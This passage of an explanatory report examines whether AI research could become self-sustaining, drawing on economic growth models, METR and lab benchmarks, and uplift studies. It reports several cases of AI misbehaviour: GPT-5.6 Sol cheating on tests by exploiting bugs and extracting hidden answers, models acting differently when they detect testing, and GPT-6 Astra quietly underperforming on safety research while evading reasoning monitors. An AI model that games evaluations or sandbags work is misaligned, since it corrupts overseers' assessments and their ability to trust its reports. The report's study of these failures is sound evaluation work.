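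Others have used different fields and methods. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software doubling times with the growth of research inputs in several areas of AI in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for both language models and vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

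| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

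Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data are weak and the models behind such estimates are misspecified. One problem is deciding what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but computing power for experiments has grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has grown roughly threefold a year. If computing power made up half of research effort, Tadepalli's figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.94.

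Davidson and Houlden nevertheless think a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That probability seems hard to defend to within ten or twenty points while *r* is this uncertain.

### When experiments run short

The growth law counts only researchers and leaves out the bottleneck in chips for experiments. How much that bottleneck matters depends on how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing them better or running them on small models. They are complements when σ is below 1,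 and extra researchers then mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ changes the condition for an explosion after AI has become able to replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, the loop sustains itself when *r* is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be larger, because only part of the research input is growing. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, *r* has to be above 2.
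- If σ is below 1, no positive β will do. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even in the last case, progress could speed up a great deal before reaching the limit, so the size of the limit matters at least as much as whether there is one. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. That is six times the pace at which OpenAI has said it would halt. At σ = 0.5, the same formula with equal weights allows research effort only to double.

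To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This shift was large enough to produce an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make computing power and staff close substitutes.

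Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ again, measuring experiments by how many a company could afford to run on models near the size of the best ones. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test ideas at that scale, which keeps growing. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies put a growing share of their spending into them, as they would if nothing else could replace them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

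The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate mostly reflects changes in headcount. The first estimate isn't robust either. When they calculated computing prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

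History offers some evidence against the simplest form of the bottleneck. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that the ratio of researchers to computing power had changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this compelling against the basic formula, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments. Research described in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a reason to take that version seriously, because it found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

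A shortage of chips for training could have a similar effect, because some algorithms help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, AIs doing the research could keep discovering such algorithms, but new models would stop improving until the company had more chips.

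### Tasks that AI cannot do

The condition *r* > 1 assumes that AI can do all of AI research and that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI running on one chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more kinds of work, but the company then has to spread the same computing power across more tasks.

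Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. The efficiency version is 1.07, as shown in the table, and the capability version is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that the ranges only span the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws.

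That ranking may partly reflect how Tadepalli estimated capability. No one outside the companies has a list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But choosing which problems to study may be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to how long it takes. If so, the human share could shrink much more slowly than the estimate predicts. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

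### How long each round takes

The growth law treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to build, train and test a better model before that model can help with research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how this delay changes the mathematics. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the length of one full cycle of improvement.

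If generations have a minimum length, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so the result is finite, however large the improvements are. A singularity, Ord's term for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

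In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But a new generation of chips needs factories and machine tools as well as ideas. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero in any feedback loop that matters.

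Ord finds it more plausible that automation would shorten each round and raise the growth rate for a period, followed by steady exponential growth at machine speed and eventually a plateau. This result still allows growth to accelerate through many doublings. In the example with λ = 0.6, if the first doubling takes a year and each generation doubles *A*, generation times would reach a floor of one month only after about 36 doublings, when the software would be tens of billions of times better. Some other limit would probably have intervened by then. Ord also points out that a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year even if the shape of the curve never changed.

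For an assessor, the more awkward conclusion is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. Suppose that monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept climbing by ten points a month. Growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as evidence for an explosion, though limited evidence. (Ord's paper uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition as λ/β.)

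The choice of measure can also mislead, because the same AI progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. A time horizon could even become infinite without anything dramatic happening, since that would only mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Generation time is simpler to measure because a company knows when it started and finished each model. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report it, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

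### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of this gain is lost, for example because staff can't review all the AI's results or there are no chips to test them. Hardening is how much more difficult research becomes after the same improvement. If an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, but only half of that gain is realized and hardening lowers productivity by 4%, the reproduction number is 5/4, or 1.25, and the improvement's effects grow from one cycle to the next.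 If hardening lowers productivity by 6% instead, the number is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the effects die out.

If the whole gain survives and software follows Jones's law, the reproduction number is λ/β, the same *r* as before. The more general version shows why the pace of progress is a poor guide to whether the loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and more chips speed up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally, so the reproduction number doesn't change. A company can therefore progress very fast while its number is below 1, and it can also cross 1 without any visible jump.

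Delays also limit how quickly improvements compound. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least 19 months to double, no matter how much the company spends. The amplification may also be temporary, because the growing difficulty of finding improvements can outweigh the gains as a research approach nears its limits.

Burtsev's most useful addition for an outside assessor is that laboratories can sustain the loop together even if none could alone, because they read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and that each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together their number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but inspectors who checked each laboratory separately would miss this.

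None of these quantities has a good estimate yet. Existing tests measure how well models do research tasks, but Burtsev notes that they don't measure how much a better model raises the productivity of later research. The length of the development cycle is probably the easiest quantity to estimate, and the transfer between companies is probably the hardest because no single company can see all of it.

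### A threshold in points

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a condition that someone could check with existing data. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, which is *r* again;
- how much research effort rises as models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become as algorithms improve.

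For *r* they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the last quantity from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On this scale, making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. They can't estimate the remaining quantity well, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher.

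Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

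Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes it less likely that the loop is already self-sustaining. But 9% is an average, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress run as high as tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% average, so the loop would count as self-sustaining.

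The economic model also shows how a loop could sustain itself only in some areas, or only for a while. AI might keep getting better at making algorithms more efficient but not at other skills that people would pay for. It might also speed up one part of model-building until another part becomes the limit. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

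Better models also bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for the next models. This feedback loop is slower than the one that runs on software alone, but it could keep progress accelerating even if *r* were below 1. Concluding that software alone can't sustain the acceleration therefore rules out only the fastest form of self-improvement.

### Arguments against a runaway

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that growth on this scale would have to overcome diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits. Drug research, for example, has had diminishing returns. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United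 States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

The growth law already includes diminishing returns, as the exponent β, so the question is whether they are strong enough to prevent acceleration. Moore's law, another of Thorstad's examples, suggests that they need not be. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by increasing its research effort to match. Research effort doubled about 4 times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of about 5. A loop with those returns would have accelerated if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort.

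Thorstad replies that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Ord's point about scales weakens the chess example, because chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. But neither ratings nor odds measure how much more AI research a better system could do, and Thorstad's doubt about that still stands.

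The argument from bottlenecks is strongest against unlimited growth. In Thorstad's example, one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, so the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. But a tenfold speedup would still exceed Anthropic's twofold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold one. METR looked for such bottlenecks inside Anthropic in 2026, and its findings are better evidence about the near future than a general argument can be.

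Thorstad also criticises a well-known argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than other people but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. This agrees with Ord's mathematics, and it means that the value of *r* today, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether growth will accelerate later.

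The computer scientist Drew McDermott bases his objection on computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many problems, the best known methods take about twice as long for each item added. Such a program that can handle 50 items in an hour could handle only 60 on a computer a thousand times faster. If designing better AI is like this, each generation's extra ability will produce a smaller improvement than the last one's did.

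The usual reply is that such results mostly concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. AI researchers only need a better network than the one they have, and they have made enormous progress with methods that almost never find the best one. In terms of the growth law, McDermott's worry is that β will rise as software improves. So far, algorithmic efficiency has kept multiplying as research effort grew. We wouldn't expect that if each small gain took twice the work of the last, but it doesn't show how far away the harder problems are.

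### What an assessor would need to know

| Quantity | Why it matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (*r*) | Sets whether gains outrun rising difficulty | Central estimates from 0.83 to 1.89, mostly with ranges that include 1 |
| Substitution between researchers and experiments (σ) | Sets whether a shortage of chips caps the loop | About 2.6 or about 0, depending on what counts as an experiment |
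| Share of research tasks AI can do | Sets how much work still waits for people | Companies publish totals but not the task lists behind them |
| Research productivity gained from a more capable model | Links one generation to the next | Roughly 9% per index point, from engineers' own reports |
| Generation time | Limits how fast gains can compound | Companies could report it easily; nobody knows how short it can get |
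| Transfer between companies | Could sustain a loop that no single company can | No estimates |

Models that use these quantities to predict dates are subject to all of this uncertainty, but filling some of the gaps would help much more than filling others. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Because the model leaves out experiments, σ may deserve at least as much attention as efficiency progress.

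Companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing what they achieve, using AI systems in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because they decide every week how to allocate computing power.

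## Testing what the system can do in AI research

The economic models require an estimate of how much of AI research AI can do. The most direct way to get one is to give an AI system some research tasks and see how well it does, but the result depends a good deal on which tasks the testers choose, how much time they allow and how they grade the work.

### How to build a test

The testers first choose tasks. Each should resemble the work of AI researchers, such as making a training program run faster, but be short enough to finish in hours or days and end in a result that a computer can score. The testers then pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and record how long they take and how well they do. The model gets the same instructions as the people, along with a budget of time, money or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). It works through a scaffold, which is software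 that lets it run commands and use the output to choose the next step. Finally, the testers grade the results and check for cheating.

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published an early test of this kind, RE-Bench, in 2024. It has seven machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, and the testers' own strong solution scores 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

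Whether people or AI did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time. Someone who ran only the two-hour version might have concluded that AI had already overtaken human researchers.

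### Where research tests stand in late 2026

Models now do very well at tests in which the goal is fixed and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives three examples:

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported bug in a real program | Below 5% | Near the maximum two years later |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data | About 20% in 2024 | Near the maximum fifteen months later |
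| Anthropic's training-code test | Make a program that trains a small AI model run faster | About 3 times as fast (May 2025) | About 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in Anthropic's test run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speed-up, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparisons with earlier models and with people are more informative.

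OpenAI used five tests to assess GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. Astra had to find out why experiments at OpenAI had failed, write fast programs for an OpenAI chip, and train a small language model in less time. It also had to improve an already trained model on a fixed budget and compete on problems from machine-learning contests. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model it had released to meet its High threshold for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the five tests alone give a great picture, but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

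METR found a similar pattern when it examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In one test, MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

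### From task lengths to a time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because 30% on a hard test may show more ability than 60% on an easy one. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task as the time a human needs to complete it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, including RE-Bench's seven. The tasks took people from about a second to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

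A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR finds the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the model's results, and can then calculate the task length for any other success rate, such as 80%.

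The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, a gentle slope where each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model often failed at tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and sometimes succeeded at much longer ones.

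The five hours in a five-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

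The human times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might therefore take an experienced colleague two hours or less. A company deciding whether AI could replace its own researchers would need to compare the AI with the experienced colleague.

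### Why the readings have become so loose

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. It later found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different answers, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated:

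| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR has since evaluated newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but Sol's results show how much an estimate can depend on a few long tasks.

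The fitted curve is reliable only when there are enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. As a model improves, it passes most of the short tasks, leaving only a few long ones for estimating where its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks and passes five. Its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If its curve slopes as gently as Opus 4.5's, a 20% rate would put its 50% horizon at about 2 hours, and an 80% rate would put it above 200 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range but can't replace results on longer ones.

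Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

A handful of results can also shift the central estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted online, attributes the discrepancy to the model's failure on every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. When METR (2026) tested some of its own modelling choices, it found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by only 10 to 15%, a much smaller effect than that of the rule on cheating.

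Errors of this kind matter less for comparing models than for judging any one of them. If tasks of a certain length are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the trend may still be about right. A threshold set at a particular horizon, such as two months, would also require the estimates themselves to be accurate.

### Testing research judgement

Most of these tests give the model a goal, but much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this skill using real sessions from January to March 2026 between its researchers and Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that didn't help. Various Claude models saw the session only up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned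 out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did.

The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, sampling error alone could shift each percentage by about eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

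Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative to a mistake has a good chance of looking better, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong at about two-thirds of all such moments, and they presumably go wrong less often than that.

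The 20% result makes it less likely that the judge simply favours AI-written answers. But nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge compared a path whose outcome it knew with an untested one. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone had already chosen. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still lags well behind people at the separate skill of choosing what to investigate.

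### An open-ended project run by agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which a team of Claude agents ran a whole research project in AI safety. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings and decided what to do next.

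Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per hour of work.

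This is stronger evidence of research ability than a bug fix, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. However, two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. RE-Bench showed how much differences in working time can affect results, although there the extra time favoured people. A company may not care that the agents needed more hours if it can run many at once and each hour costs little.

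People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A clear score lets agents improve by trial and error, but few research questions have one. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products, so the chips needed for large experiments could remain a bottleneck.

### Tasks that are too easy, or too easy to grade

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called even its enlarged task set nearly saturated. Replacing such a test takes a lot of work. If two people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, they would need 4,000 hours in total, well over the total for the original set, and the new tasks might soon be saturated too.

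When models score too high for tests to be informative, companies rely on judgement instead. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by February 2026, so it based its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The staff knew the work far better than any test could represent it, but there were only 16 of them, and all worked for the company whose model they were judging.

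Tasks that a computer can grade also tend to be tidier than real research, with clear instructions, quick feedback and an obvious stopping point. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. A program can also pass its tests without being good enough for colleagues to build on, and in later work METR found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

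A reasonable reply to this objection is that messiness might delay the automation of research without preventing it. Performance on the messier tasks improved at about the same rate as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. But even the messier tasks were tidy enough for a computer to grade, so the comparison can't show whether AI is improving as quickly at choosing a research direction.

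### Weak elicitation

A model that lacks an ability can get the same low score as one whose testers failed to draw the ability out. For example, the scaffold may hide an error message, the budget may run out halfway through, or the model may refuse a task that resembles something forbidden.

METR tries to prevent this by first running a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It does this before running the main set so that it isn't adjusting the scaffold to the tasks that count. After the main run, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably so that METR would not mistake refusals for inability.

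The process takes at least a week or two for each model, and it can't guarantee success. A company with thousands of engineers using a model every day may find ways of working with it that outside testers never try. An outside test score, after removing any points the model earned by cheating, is therefore best treated as a lower limit on what the model can do at its developer.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

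Better scaffolds don't help if the model behaves differently during a test. METR finds that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and that they behave better as a result. It warns that capable models might also hold back on tests of ability. Transformer reported in September that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw so much awareness of being tested in GPT-6 Astra that it attached a warning to its results. GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of this awareness.

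In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling its users. OpenAI made two versions of the same programming tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The gap nearly disappeared once OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

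When measuring research ability, the size of the effect matters more than the motive. A tester whose tasks looked like safety research could have underestimated Astra by more than a third and blamed the difficulty of the tasks. Reading the model's reasoning would not have reliably revealed the problem. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI acknowledging that in most of the sessions where its researchers first noticed the underperformance, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors did not flag it.

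That weakens a check testers have relied on. In 2025 METR used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025). The check still catches some cases, but in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring. Matched tasks like OpenAI's are a useful addition because they compare what the model does, whatever its reasoning contains. But they can detect only the differences that someone thought to test, and they would miss a model that held back equally on both versions of a task.

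### What low and high scores are worth

A low score is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have scored higher. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain kind of research, and a model that can't do it would fail the test 95% of the time. The model then fails. If elicitation is good enough that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the probability that this model is capable drops to about 10%. If elicitation is so weak that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, the probability drops only to 39%.

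METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The main test couldn't support this conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. The argument is reasonable, but it would be least reliable for a model that had jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case that matters most.

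A high score earned without cheating shows that a model has an ability, but not that lacking this ability was what limited research, that the company has the chips to use it, or that the gains will continue. Anthropic's training-code test, for example, doesn't show whether gains will continue, because each new model starts with the same slow program and can find all the easy improvements again. In a self-sustaining loop, each model would start with code that its predecessors had already improved. A better test would give each new model the best code so far and measure how much further it could improve it.

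## Measuring how much AI speeds up real research work

Uplift compares what researchers get done with AI to what the same researchers would have got done without it. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe both. Unlike a test score, it depends on how much a model helps researchers on their own projects, where they also have to explain the task, check the result and wait for experiments.

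Assessors have tried randomised trials, surveys, counts of output and estimates of how much work people delegate to AI. The results range from a slowdown to an eightfold increase. AI improved a lot between the earliest and latest measurements, but the methods also measure different things.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It gave a figure of about four for the productivity uplift that staff got from the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders couldn't tell what this meant. Greenblatt separates four questions that it might answer:

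- If everyone at the company lost AI but could work faster at everything, including meetings, how much faster would they have to be to make up for it? (This is serial uplift.)
- If the company lost AI but could hire more people like its present staff, how many times as many would it need? (This is parallel uplift.)
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What fraction of the work does AI do?

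The same company could truthfully give four very different answers. Having ten times as many people helps less than having the same people work ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others and larger teams need more coordination. The question about last week's work can produce an even higher figure. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The speed-up on that task is very large, but the researcher would never have built the chart without AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the last two questions relatively useless because both ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

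Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial uplift at Anthropic in April was about 1.55. If Greenblatt had been persuaded that it was 4, Greenblatt's median forecast for AI matching people at AI research would have dropped from five years to about two and a half.

### A randomised trial and its successor

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on uplift, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks about equally hard on average, so a consistent difference in completion time should come from AI.

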